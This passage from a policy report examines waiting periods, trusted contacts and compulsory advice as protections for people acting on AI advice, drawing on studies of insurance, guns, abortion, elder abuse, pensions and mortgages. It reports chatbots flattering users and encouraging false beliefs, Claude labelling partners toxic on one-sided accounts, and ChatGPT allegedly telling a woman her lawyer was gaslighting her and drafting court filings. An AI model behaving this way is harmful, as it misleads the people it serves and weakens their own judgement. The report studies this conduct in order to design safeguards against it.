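The ACCC now recommends replacing Australia's right to cancel uninvited sales with a requirement that the buyer confirm the purchase within a set period, separately from the sales conversation, before the seller can take payment. Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short* and Energy Consumers Australia's *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026) express disappointment that the ACCC did not recommend banning uninvited sales.

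### A pause in the car showroom

Since 2015, British car dealers have worked under a rule much like the Australian proposal when selling guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance. If a car is stolen or written off, ordinary insurance may pay less than the owner paid for the car or still owes on it, and GAP insurance covers the difference. Dealers sold nearly all GAP insurance, usually alongside the car. It was poor value, with only £10 of every £100 in premiums going to claims.

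In September 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced two requirements at once for dealers selling GAP insurance. Dealers had to give customers written information, including the fact that other firms sold the product, and wait two clear days after introducing it before completing a sale. However, a customer who was sure could contact the dealer and buy it the next day. Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018) assessed the results for the FCA in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*.

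Dealers' GAP sales fell by 6% in the first year of the rule and were only 2% below their old level in the second, but more people were buying cars on credit, which would normally have raised GAP sales. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, Brauner and colleagues used sales records from 41 firms to compare GAP with insurance for tyres and alloy wheels, which the rule did not cover. Sales of the two products had followed similar trends before 2015. If sales of wheel cover had then risen from 100 to 120 while GAP sales stayed at 100, for example, GAP sales would be about 17% lower than expected.

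The rule cut dealers' GAP sales by an estimated 19%, with a range of 16% to 23%. The method assumes that, without the rule, sales of GAP and wheel cover would have continued to move together. The estimate would be too high if salespeople who couldn't complete a GAP sale on the day pushed wheel cover instead.

Among people who bought GAP insurance from dealers, the share who shopped around rose from 17% in a 2014 survey to 45% in a 2018 survey. The surveys recruited people differently, so the exact increase is uncertain, but that difference probably doesn't account for all of it.

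Few people switched to a cheaper seller. By the second year, dealers charged an average of £387 and separate sellers £162, yet separate sellers gained at most 13 sales for every 100 that dealers lost. Most of the other customers dealers lost apparently went without GAP insurance. The FCA thinks this was mainly a good result, because 59% of dealers' customers in the earlier survey had not thought of buying GAP insurance before the day they bought it. It accepts that some people may have given up cover that suited them. It estimates that consumers gained £26 million to £28 million a year, while firms spent £5 million to £8 million on introducing the changes and £1 million a year after that.

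The evaluation cannot separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the information. Among dealers' customers, 88% found the information useful and 76% found the time to think useful. Among people who bought GAP insurance elsewhere, the figures were 64% and 83%. But 63% of dealers' customers believed they had completed the purchase on the same day. Either some dealers ignored the pause, or customers were recalling the day they decided to buy rather than the day they signed.

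This is still the best evidence that a wait can help someone like Denise, at least with the gold. Like many GAP customers, she first heard the idea and agreed to it on the same day. A wait may help less with the restaurant, which she decided on a year ago, because Brauner and colleagues think the rule had little effect on people who had decided about GAP insurance before buying the car. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* similarly reports that buyers rarely use cancellation rights when they have already had a long time to cool off between starting a purchase and signing the contract.

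### Waiting to buy a gun or end a marriage

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to wait for a gun or a divorce, so they rely on natural experiments, in which a change in the law affects some places and not others.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared US states before and after they changed their waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Gun homicides were about 17% lower when buyers had to wait. They also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a wait of up to five days from 1994 to 1998 on states that had no equivalent. This is a better test because those states had not chosen the wait in response to their own crime rates. It also pointed to fewer gun homicides. The results suggested fewer gun suicides too, but that finding depended more on the statistical model.

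In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) found almost the opposite pattern. Delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5% but had no clear effect on homicides. The two studies cover different years and define the laws differently. Relatively few states changed their rules, often when crime was already rising or falling for other reasons, and the Brady Act introduced background checks as well as waits. A modest reduction in suicide seems better supported than a 17% fall in homicide, partly because a suicidal crisis can pass within days, before the wait ends.

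South Korean courts introduced a compulsory wait for couples divorcing by mutual consent, but not all at the same time. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) used this difference in timing and found that fewer couples went through with a divorce where they had to wait. This is partly relevant to someone whose chatbot has taken their side against a spouse for weeks. However, both spouses had to agree to these divorces, so the wait gave either of them a chance to withdraw. Some couples may also have separated without a divorce, or divorced later.

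Both sets of studies count events, which is more informative for guns than for marriages. Preventing a death is clearly a benefit, but a couple who don't divorce may have repaired their marriage or may still be miserable in it.

### The cost to people who had already decided

A wait also delays people whose first decision was right. The evidence is clearest for abortion, where many US states have required women to receive counselling and then wait. In *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts and colleagues (2016) followed women at four Utah clinics. Of the 309 they reached three weeks after the counselling visit, 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one, a ratio of about eleven to one. The study had no comparison group without a wait, so some of the 8% might have changed their minds anyway. The women who went ahead waited an average of eight days, because they had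 to fit a second appointment around work, travel and the clinic's timetable.

Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New evidence on the effects of mandatory waiting periods for abortion*, studied a Tennessee law that required an extra visit at least 48 hours before an abortion. The law increased the share of abortions that took place in the second trimester by more than half. Later abortions are more expensive and somewhat riskier.

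Few women seem to regret the decision that these laws delay. In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca and colleagues (2020) interviewed women for five years after an abortion, and about 95% said it had been the right decision. Only around four in ten of the women invited agreed to take part, so the true figure could be lower.

A required extra visit may matter more than the time to reflect. *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (Joyce and colleagues, 2009), a review of earlier studies, found that Mississippi's law, which required two visits, led to fewer and later abortions and more travel to other states. Laws that allowed counselling by telephone or post had little measurable effect. For Denise, confirming a transfer online after two weeks would be much less of a burden than attending an appointment, although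 both might count in law as a fourteen-day wait.

Buyers can get angry about much smaller delays. Sovern recounts that a 1974 US law, RESPA, prevented people from completing a house purchase until at least twelve days after they had received certain information about its costs. Some purchases took far longer, and some people suspected lenders of dragging out the process to discredit the law. Home buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game, chanting "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law.

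For many financial decisions, waiting costs little. If moving to a better-diversified portfolio gains Denise $1,800 a year, as Baldinger's estimate implied, a fourteen-day delay costs her about $70. A market move during the wait could cost her far more, or it could benefit her.

Waiting periods are hardest to apply to urgent decisions, such as leaving a violent partner. South Korean courts can shorten or waive the divorce wait in cases of violence. A rule for AI-advised decisions would need a similar exception, but a form that lets people tick "urgent" offers little protection to someone whose chatbot has convinced her that the price of gold will double by the weekend. Somebody would have to check the claim, as banks do when they hold suspicious payments, so a waiting period would not remove the need for human review.

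### The objection from paternalism

Denise is a competent adult spending her own money. If she wants to back her nephew today, it isn't obvious why she should have to wait, particularly when the law doesn't stop her from buying a sports car. A wait also delays someone who has spent a year comparing pension funds for as long as someone who chose one that afternoon.

The usual reply draws on a distinction by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that a competent, informed person has made freely. Soft paternalism intervenes only when a choice may be ill-informed or not fully voluntary. A waiting period looks soft because Denise can still do what she wants afterwards, and the delay tests whether she still wants it. The case for waiting is stronger if a chatbot has given her only the arguments for one side.

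That reply assumes that people who impose waits want a more considered decision, whatever it turns out to be. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) tested how 2,702 American adults write such rules. Each set rules for a stranger who would choose how many of 25 boxes to open. Every box added $20, except for one that wiped out all the winnings. The rule-writers could cap the number of boxes. About a quarter could also make the stranger wait a day before choosing, which didn't lengthen the survey for the stranger.

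When people could impose a wait on the stranger, 39% did. They treated the wait as an extra restriction rather than a gentler substitute for a cap. About 65% of those with both options set a cap, compared with 68% of those who could only set a cap in otherwise identical conditions. Altogether, 78% of those with both options restricted the stranger in some way.

The rule-writers also had a particular outcome in mind. On average, they thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes. They expected someone choosing at once to open about 12.2, and someone who had waited a day to open about 11.1. The average winnings from opening k boxes are

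20 × k × (25 − k) / 25

dollars, which is highest at 12 or 13 boxes, at about $125. The rule-writers therefore expected the wait to move strangers away from the number that pays best and towards their own more cautious preference. Caution is perfectly reasonable when one box can wipe out everything, but whether to be cautious was the stranger's decision. The rule-writers did not, on average, expect strangers who waited to be any happier with the result.

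A game with boxes is very different from pension law, and most rule-writers who could impose a wait chose not to. But US abortion law raises the same suspicion, because some supporters of waits wanted fewer abortions regardless of how carefully women had considered them. For three decades, the Supreme Court stopped states from banning early abortions but let most of them impose waits. Grossmann describes waits as an indirect policy that states no longer need now that they can ban abortion outright.

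Waits on AI-advised transfers could attract the same kind of support. Denise's pension provider earns fees on her $420,000 while it holds the money, so it gains whenever she abandons a transfer, whether or not the transfer would have been good for her. A wait is easier to defend if it is short and applies equally to transfers in and out. Denise could also choose a wait herself, by asking her provider in advance to hold any large transfer for two weeks. This largely answers the objection that waits are paternalistic, but like other voluntary checks, it may miss the people who most need it.

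### Waiting with the chatbot still open

Under Harrison's proposal, someone who signs a contract at home would have to contact the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it, or the contract would lapse. Harrison argues that this would work best if the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime.

That is hard to reconcile with Harrison and Newton's results, in which nobody acted without a prompt. A ban on seller contact removes the reminder along with the pressure. A neutral message from someone who gains nothing from the answer would be better. For Denise, it could state the amount, the tax due and her deadline for replying, in words written by a regulator rather than her pension provider.

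Barring contact with a chatbot is much harder. A door-to-door seller calls on the buyer, but Denise opens the chat herself, and the company that runs a general-purpose chatbot may not know she has a transfer pending. The ban would therefore have to apply to her, and no pension provider could enforce it. It would also stop her from looking up the tax rules or asking for the case against gold. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that even a flattering AI can give people useful information.

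A narrower ban could work where the same company gives the advice and carries out the transaction, as the wealth-management platform in Baldinger's study does. During the wait, the law could let the platform's assistant answer questions but forbid it to send reminders that encourage the customer to go ahead. This would give the company less opportunity to influence the decision, but Denise could still seek reassurance.

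No published experiment has varied whether people can keep talking to a chatbot during a waiting period. The effects of AI persuasion fade only partly within weeks, and further conversations could sustain Denise's enthusiasm for gold, or weaken it if she starts asking what might go wrong. Car buyers considered GAP insurance away from the showroom, so the fall in its sales may be a poor guide to how many AI-advised plans a wait would stop.

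The ACCC's requirement that buyers confirm separately from the sales conversation is easier to apply to AI. Denise would confirm the transfer with her pension provider, by telephone or on the provider's form, rather than by pressing a button in the chat. The rule would also have to prevent an AI agent with access to her accounts from confirming for her. If an agent could confirm automatically on the fourteenth day, the transfer would go ahead unless she stopped it, and the requirement would no longer protect her if she did nothing.

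## Natural experiments with outside advice and trusted contacts

A waiting period gives Denise time, but it doesn't require her to tell anyone else about her plan. Some laws bring in another person, usually because legislators worry that somebody is deceiving or pressuring the person making the decision. Many American states let financial professionals call an older client's relative or friend before releasing the client's money. Britain requires people to take advice before they give up a guaranteed pension, and Illinois briefly made some mortgage applicants see a counsellor.

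### Trusted contacts and payment holds

American financial firms must tell the Treasury about suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. These reports often came after the money had left the victim's account, when it was hard to recover. Privacy laws also made it difficult for advisers to ask a client's family whether anything was wrong. In 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association, a body of state regulators, approved the Model Act, a template for state laws that let brokers and investment advisers discuss their concerns with a client's trusted contact and hold a suspicious payment for up to 15 business days, or 25 if the authorities ask for more time.

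The Model Act applies to clients aged 65 or over and to younger adults covered by a state's adult-protection law. Professionals who put a payment on hold must investigate it and send the results to the state, but nobody rewards them for using these powers or punishes them for not using them. They do not have to call the trusted contact if they suspect that person is the thief.

By the end of 2020, thirty states had laws like the Model Act. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi compared changes in reports of elder financial abuse between states that had adopted such a law and states that had not, or had not yet. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. They found no sign of different trends before the laws took effect, and a state's earlier level of abuse, income and share of older people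 did not predict when it adopted one.

The study covers 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. After a state adopted the law, firms filed 0.186 fewer reports per county per month, a fall of about 14% from the average of 1.3. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, as the data are compatible with a fall of anything from less than 1% to 28%. The estimate also grew between versions of the paper. Carlin and colleagues put the fall at 4 to 6% in the first draft of *Deputization* (2020) and at 6 to 9% in a 2021 version. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published paper, gives 15%.

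Reports hardly changed in the first six months, but by the end of the second year there were 0.296 fewer per county per month. Firms needed time to train staff and collect the names of trusted contacts, and would-be thieves needed time to learn that an adviser might now call someone.

### Fewer reports or less abuse

Calls to trusted contacts could reduce the number of abuse reports even if thieves stole as much as before. If an adviser rings a client's son and learns that a suspicious $20,000 cheque really is for a new roof, the adviser has nothing left to report.

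Police records help settle the question, because a call that clears up a misunderstanding doesn't change the number of crimes in which somebody lost money. Carlin and colleagues used FBI data on financial crimes recorded by local police to compare victims aged 65 or over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. The younger group has the same economy and police but is mostly not covered by the new laws. Relative to that group, crimes against older people fell by about 4% after one year and 7% after two. The drop was larger for thefts of more than about $700, which are more likely to involve money that an adviser handles.

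However, chance could explain the changes in the first two years, because the fall in the number of crimes becomes statistically significant only in the third. The later figures also come from the few states whose laws had been in force long enough. Police records miss thefts that victims are too ashamed to report. The FBI data make it more likely that abuse really fell, but they don't establish by how much.

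Other checks support the same conclusion. Firms did not file fewer reports about insider trading or terrorist financing, so they had not become less diligent about reporting in general. Reports of elder abuse also did not fall among money-transfer businesses, which seldom employ the brokers and advisers who gained the new powers.

### Who benefited, and whether firms misused the power

Reports fell further in counties where residents had fewer Facebook friendships with one another, and in counties with fewer religious congregations per person. This suggests that the laws helped isolated people most, which makes sense because a client who sees a daughter every Sunday already has someone to notice a strange cheque. But both measures describe counties rather than individual clients, so they don't show directly that the most isolated clients gained the most.

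Reports also fell further in counties with more investment advisers, and did not fall in counties with no advisers or brokers. Brokers seem to have made less difference than advisers, perhaps because they often handle single transactions and know their clients less well.

Professionals rarely needed to hold a payment. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms handled nine out of ten cases by calling the trusted contact. In 2018, about 14% of reports made under the Model Act involved a hold, according to the 2021 version. Some of the effect probably came from relatives who heard about the new powers and so never tried to take the money.

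A firm could misuse a hold to keep a client's money, since many advisers charge a percentage of the assets they manage. Carlin and colleagues found no significant increase in regulatory action against advisers and brokers after the laws took effect, and customer complaints did not rise. This is good evidence against serious abuse but weaker evidence against needless delays, because someone who waits three weeks for her own money may not file a complaint. Nobody has counted how many of the held payments were legitimate, so we don't know how much the laws harmed clients who were making good decisions.

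### Compulsory pension advice in Britain

A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Some holders can exchange it for a lump sum to invest, which gives them more freedom but means they could run out of money. In the UK, anyone who wants to do this with a pension worth more than £30,000 must first take advice from an authorised adviser.

The FCA thinks a transfer is unlikely to suit most people. But Financial Reporter's *FCA announces further action against DB transfer firms* describes an FCA survey of 3,015 firms, of which 1,454 had recommended a transfer to at least three-quarters of their clients. The pensions were worth £352,303 on average.

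FCA staff then examined 377 client files from 55 firms. The FCA's *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020) reports that 55% of the files contained suitable advice, 17% contained unsuitable advice, and 28% lacked important information, such as what the client expected to spend in retirement. The FCA had picked firms that looked risky and mostly looked at recommendations to transfer, so DB transfer advice as a whole was probably better. Even so, 55% is far below the suitability rate of around 90% that the FCA's *Defined benefit pension transfers* gives for the wider advice market.

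The worst results came from the British Steel pension scheme. A restructuring in 2017 gave 44,000 members the chance to leave, with little time to decide. Almost 8,000 left, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel pension scheme* (2022), and Financial Institutions News reports that 95% of them had taken advice. Advisers often recommended the mistake that the rule was meant to prevent. When the FCA reviewed 192 cases, it judged the advice suitable in 21% and unsuitable in 47%; the rest lacked important information.

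One reason is that firms on contingent fees were paid only if the transfer went ahead, as International Adviser explains, so they earned nothing for advising a steelworker to stay in the scheme. The second adviser in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments had no such conflict of interest, but British law required steelworkers to consult an adviser who might have one. The FCA banned contingent fees in October 2020, but an adviser who expects to manage the money after a transfer may still prefer that the client transfer.

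None of this shows that savers would have been better off without the rule, because there is no comparison group of similar savers who didn't have to take advice. Some advisers did talk clients out of transferring. The consultancy Huntswood (2019) reports that 9,534 clients, 13% of those advised to stay, transferred anyway. About 64,000 others did not override the advice, although some of them might have stayed without it.

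Compulsory advice can also become hard to find. The number of firms offering advice on these transfers more than halved between 2018 and 2022, according to the National Audit Office, and insurance against claims became much more expensive. If no firm will take on a client, the client can't transfer, even if the plan is sensible. The FCA proposed simpler and cheaper forms of advice in 2026, but Transact's *FCA CP26/10* notes that these are not intended for defined-benefit transfers.

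### Mortgage counselling in Chicago

In September 2006, Illinois began requiring some mortgage applicants in ten Chicago zip codes to discuss their loan offer with a certified housing counsellor. Applicants with low credit scores needed counselling for any loan. Those with higher scores needed it only if they chose a type of loan that the state considered risky for them, such as one with a penalty for early repayment. The lender paid the $300 fee. During a session of one to two hours, the counsellor checked the borrower's income and expenses, explained the offer, and recorded any concerns in a state database, but the borrower could still take the loan.

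Counsellors saw about 1,200 borrowers. They told around half that they couldn't afford the loan or could barely afford it, and they found signs of fraud in 9% of cases.

*The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) compared loans in these zip codes with loans in similar parts of Chicago, before and during the pilot. At lenders that stayed in the market, borrowers with low scores all had to see a counsellor, but they took risky loans about as often as before. Borrowers who could avoid counselling by choosing a safer loan often did. For example, those with middling scores became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to take loans that required counselling. The published version, *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (2020), put the reduction among people who could avoid counselling at between 10 and 40%.

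Records of 191 sessions suggest why the advice itself had so little effect. Borrowers abandoned 19% of the loans, and did so more often if the counsellor had called the loan unaffordable or fraudulent. But about half of the problem loans that went ahead did so unchanged. Many sessions took place only days before the borrower expected the money. Anyone who found another lender also had to repeat the counselling, so the rule discouraged shopping around for a better loan.

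The effect on lenders was much larger. The rule applied only to lenders with a state licence. *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) found that 43 of the 89 state-licensed lenders that had been active in the area stopped lending there during the pilot, more than double the rate of withdrawal in similar areas. The number of loans from state-licensed lenders fell by 61%, and lenders outside the rule did not make up the difference. Some of the lenders that left probably did so because a clerical error could cost them the right to foreclose, and others may have wanted to show how disruptive the rule was.

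Defaults also fell, at least among the riskiest borrowers. For people with low credit scores who borrowed from state-licensed lenders, the share who defaulted within 18 months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 27%. The improvement disappears when the comparison includes only lenders that stayed, so defaults fell mainly because some of the lenders with the worst loans had left, rather than because of the counsellors' advice.

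That may still have been a benefit. Some people presumably avoided a ruinous mortgage, while others lost the chance to buy a house they could have afforded. Agarwal and colleagues did not try to work out which group was larger. Residents, community groups and lenders protested, and the state suspended the pilot after 20 weeks.

### Choice, payment, power and trigger

| Arrangement | Who chooses the third person | Who pays | Power to stop the decision | What triggers contact |
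|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trusted contact | The client, in advance | Nobody | None | A professional's suspicion |
| US payment hold | The client's existing firm acts | The firm | Up to 15 business days, or 25 with an extension | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the client |
| UK pension advice | The saver, from authorised advisers | The saver, and before October 2020 sometimes only if the transfer went ahead | None, but no transfer without advice | A pension worth more than £30,000 |
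| Chicago counselling | The state limits the choice to certified agencies | The lender | None, but no mortgage without a session | A low credit score or a risky loan |

These arrangements differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, but they do reveal some practical problems for a scheme that would cover Denise.

If Denise could choose anyone as her trusted contact, she might choose the nephew. Relatives were among the suspects in 36% of 1,051 sampled elder-abuse reports that Carlin and colleagues cite. Losses averaged $50,200 when the victim knew the thief, compared with $17,000 when the thief was a stranger. A provider could ask Denise for two names and call the person who has nothing to gain from the payment.

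The British Steel cases are a strong argument against letting a reviewer's fee depend on the outcome. Illinois set a flat fee, although some lenders reportedly tried to recover it from borrowers through other charges. If Denise's pension provider paid the planner a flat fee, it would create a subtler conflict of interest. The provider earns more if she stays, so a planner who wanted more work from it might object too often to people leaving. Paying for reviews through a levy on all providers and assigning planners at random would weaken that incentive.

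Of all these outsiders, only the American professional can stop a decision, and only for a few weeks. A short hold works even on a client who doesn't want to listen, whereas the Chicago borrowers could hear a counsellor's objections and sign anyway. The hold also gives the professional time to reach the trusted contact, so Denise would talk with her sister during the wait.

The choice of trigger affects how people try to avoid review. In Chicago, avoidance did some good because the easiest way to escape counselling was to take a safer loan. If the trigger were the use of AI advice, Denise could escape review by not mentioning the chatbot, and her plan would be just as risky. If the trigger were putting more than a quarter of her savings into one business, she could escape review only by putting less into the restaurant.

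### AI advice, fraud and salesmanship

Someone acting on AI advice can look a lot like a fraud victim to a bank employee. Denise has never bought gold, suddenly wants to put $420,000 into it, has an answer to every question and hasn't told her family. Calling her sister would be useful whether the idea came from a thief, a salesperson or a chatbot, because Denise has mostly heard one side of the argument. The Model Act's larger effect in isolated places also matters here because Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering AI made people more inclined to take personal questions to it instead of to friends and family.

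The biggest difference is that most AI advice involves no ill intent. A thief wants Denise's money and a salesperson wants a commission, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually earns nothing when she buys gold. The chatbot can still do as much damage as a salesperson if its advice is wrong.

Deterrence would therefore help less. A dishonest nephew may give up when he learns that an adviser can call his aunt's sister, but honest mistakes can't be deterred, so the trusted contact would have to catch each one. AI companies could respond to review, as the Chicago lenders did, either by improving their chatbots or by withdrawing them from discussions of pensions. Withdrawal helped in Chicago to the extent that the lenders who left had been making worse loans. If a company withdrew an assistant like the one in Baldinger's study, investors would lose advice that had probably made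 them better off.

The existing powers would also not cover many AI mistakes. A hold under the Model Act requires a reasonable belief that a payment will lead to financial exploitation, which US government auditors define as the illegal or improper use of an older adult's money. If Denise moves her savings into another account in her own name because a chatbot misstated the tax, nobody has exploited her. At 61, she is also four years below the main age threshold. Extending holds to cover her would let professionals stop a payment because it looked unwise, a far broader power than stopping a theft. The lack of complaints about the present laws is weak evidence of how firms would use this broader power.

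Reviewers of AI-advised decisions would also find it harder to know when to object. Hardly anyone benefits from sending money to a thief, so a professional with good evidence of fraud can stop the payment with little risk of blocking a good decision. But AI advice is often good, so many objections would be to good plans, as in the counting model.

Involving other people is easier when there is no ill intent. Unlike a thief, an AI company has no reason to keep Denise's sister out of the conversation, and it could have its chatbot suggest calling her before any large transfer. If a thief uses a chatbot to write a convincing pitch, there is ill intent, and the elder-abuse laws apply as they would to any other fraud.

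The restaurant case might confuse a professional more than the gold case. A woman near retirement who sends half her savings to a nephew fits the pattern of exploitation by a relative, even though this nephew is honest and she has wanted for a year to invest. Her sister could quickly clear him of theft, and might also mention that he has already closed one restaurant.

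## Records, cases and rules from AI systems in use

Nobody has to report that someone followed bad advice from a chatbot, so evidence from everyday use comes mainly from the conversations that AI companies store and the few disputes that reach a court. American financial firms, by contrast, have to report suspicious payments, which allowed researchers to check whether calls to trusted contacts reduced abuse.

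### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and holds the records. The study looked for conversations that could weaken people's control over their own lives in one of three ways. The AI might leave the user with a false belief. The user might hand over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The user might also hand over a choice or action that depends on their values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

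A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to these questions, such as requests for computer code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a rating was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that the user had acted on the AI's output or regretted doing so. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading people's chats.

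Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements, and of handing over actions, each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations.

These rates probably leave out cases like Denise's. A conversation was rated severe for false beliefs only if it contained something like a confirmed delusion or invented information. One in which a chatbot praises a doubtful restaurant would more likely be rated moderate. In the moderate and severe conversations that the researchers examined further, users handed over moral judgements in 7,883 and decisions or actions in 13,172, which would be about 0.5% and 0.9% of the sample.

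At least one of the three problems was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, which lowered the overall rates.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a model's rating of "moderate" as matching a person's rating of "mild". The first filter also missed about one in ten relevant conversations. The differences between subjects are large enough to remain despite such errors, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

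When Claude encouraged a false belief, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and seldom by making things up. The beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which a reviewer can't look up. Users tended to build on each agreement, so the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. A reviewer who checked only the claims Claude introduced would miss much of this, because the false claim often came from the user.

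Nearly all the users who received moral judgements had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it. In some conversations, Claude heard only one side but still called users' partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them.

### Ratings, actions and regret

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three problems more favorably than average.

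The ratings differed when a conversation also contained signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Those who seemed to have acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, gave ratings well below average. The low ratings are partly due to the method, because the model used regret as one of the signs. But the high ratings for false beliefs are a problem for any review scheme that relies on user complaints, because the most misled users may be the most satisfied.

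In the December sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and to have acted against their values in about 270 (0.018%). Some of those who adopted a false belief had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. Those who acted against their values had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

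Sharma and colleagues think the true numbers are higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. That is likely, but the model's mistakes could also have inflated the numbers. If it wrongly found signs of harm in one in fifty of the 13,172 conversations about handed-over actions, those errors would account for nearly all of the 270. The records also can't show what people would have done without Claude, and someone who asks an AI for a break-up message has usually already been thinking about breaking up.

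The share of rated conversations with these problems rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise came at about the same time as new Claude models, but it was gradual. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the users had changed. For example, people may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or those who left ratings may have been more troubled than before.

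Ordinary training may not remove the problem either. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision, and had it produce 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers rated highest by a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers in which Claude took over. An AI company that wanted less of this behaviour would have to train against it directly.

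The study also found that about a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have no working support from other people, which makes outside consultation difficult. Some had family or a therapist but avoided them, even when Claude recommended getting in touch. A trusted-contact scheme can do little for users with nobody to name, and those who avoid their friends may need more than a chatbot's suggestion to call one.

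### When a lawyer has already advised

A lawsuit in Chicago describes a woman who had asked her lawyer and received a clear answer. A review requirement makes most sense for people who make bad decisions because they haven't asked anyone qualified.

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI over its dealings with Graciela Dela Torre, a former claimant. She had settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it again. A year later, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement was based on errors and she wanted to reopen the case. The lawyer replied on 7 January 2025, rejecting her account and explaining that the settlement was final.

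Nippon alleges that Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement), and that ChatGPT concluded the lawyer was. She then dismissed her lawyers and, on 22 January, filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted the motion. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The judge denied the motion three weeks later, writing that Dela Torre's second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon counts 21 further motions in that case. It also lists 44 motions, demands and similar filings in a second lawsuit, and says one filing cited a court decision that doesn't exist.

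Nippon is seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and helping her abuse the courts. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that users are responsible for misusing ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT can have the knowledge or intent the claims require, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). The case was still pending in October 2026.

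If Nippon's account is accurate, Dela Torre had the right answer before she asked ChatGPT, and the lawyer had reached it without seeing any AI advice, as a good reviewer should. ChatGPT then acted as the lawyer's reviewer, with only a letter and an unhappy client's suspicion to go on. None of the experiments described earlier had an AI assess a human adviser's motives. But in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude sometimes called people in users' lives manipulative or accused them of gaslighting, which makes Nippon's story more plausible, although the chatbot in that story is a different company's.

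If her planner objects to the restaurant, Denise could do the same thing by asking the chatbot whether planners just want to keep clients' money under management. The answer could give her a reason to ignore the objection without addressing the restaurant.

Dela Torre's lawyer was qualified but not independent. The lawyer had represented her in the settlement, so agreeing that it contained errors could have meant admitting to some of them. In her motion, she also claimed that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Whether or not this was true, a client who believes such a thing has good reason to ask somebody else. A lawyer with no part in the settlement could have read the agreement and told her whether she had grounds to challenge it. ChatGPT would have served her better by suggesting such a review than by judging the letter.

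A waiting period might not have helped. She filed the motion fifteen days after the lawyer's reply, so a fourteen-day wait starting with the reply would have ended the day before. According to Nippon, she was getting legal help from ChatGPT throughout that time.

The court's binding review then kept the old case closed, but Nippon had already paid lawyers to respond, and the review didn't prevent the second lawsuit. An independent lawyer's opinion before the first motion would have cost far less, if Dela Torre had been willing to listen to it.

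A single lawsuit can't show how often this happens. Nippon chose which facts to include in its complaint, and someone whom ChatGPT correctly warns about a careless lawyer has no reason to sue OpenAI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, so the question is important. But that figure doesn't show whether those people did better or worse than they would have done without AI.

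Nippon says that OpenAI changed its terms of use in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such a clause is a weak substitute for human review because it relies on users to read it and follow it.

### Rules for people in crisis

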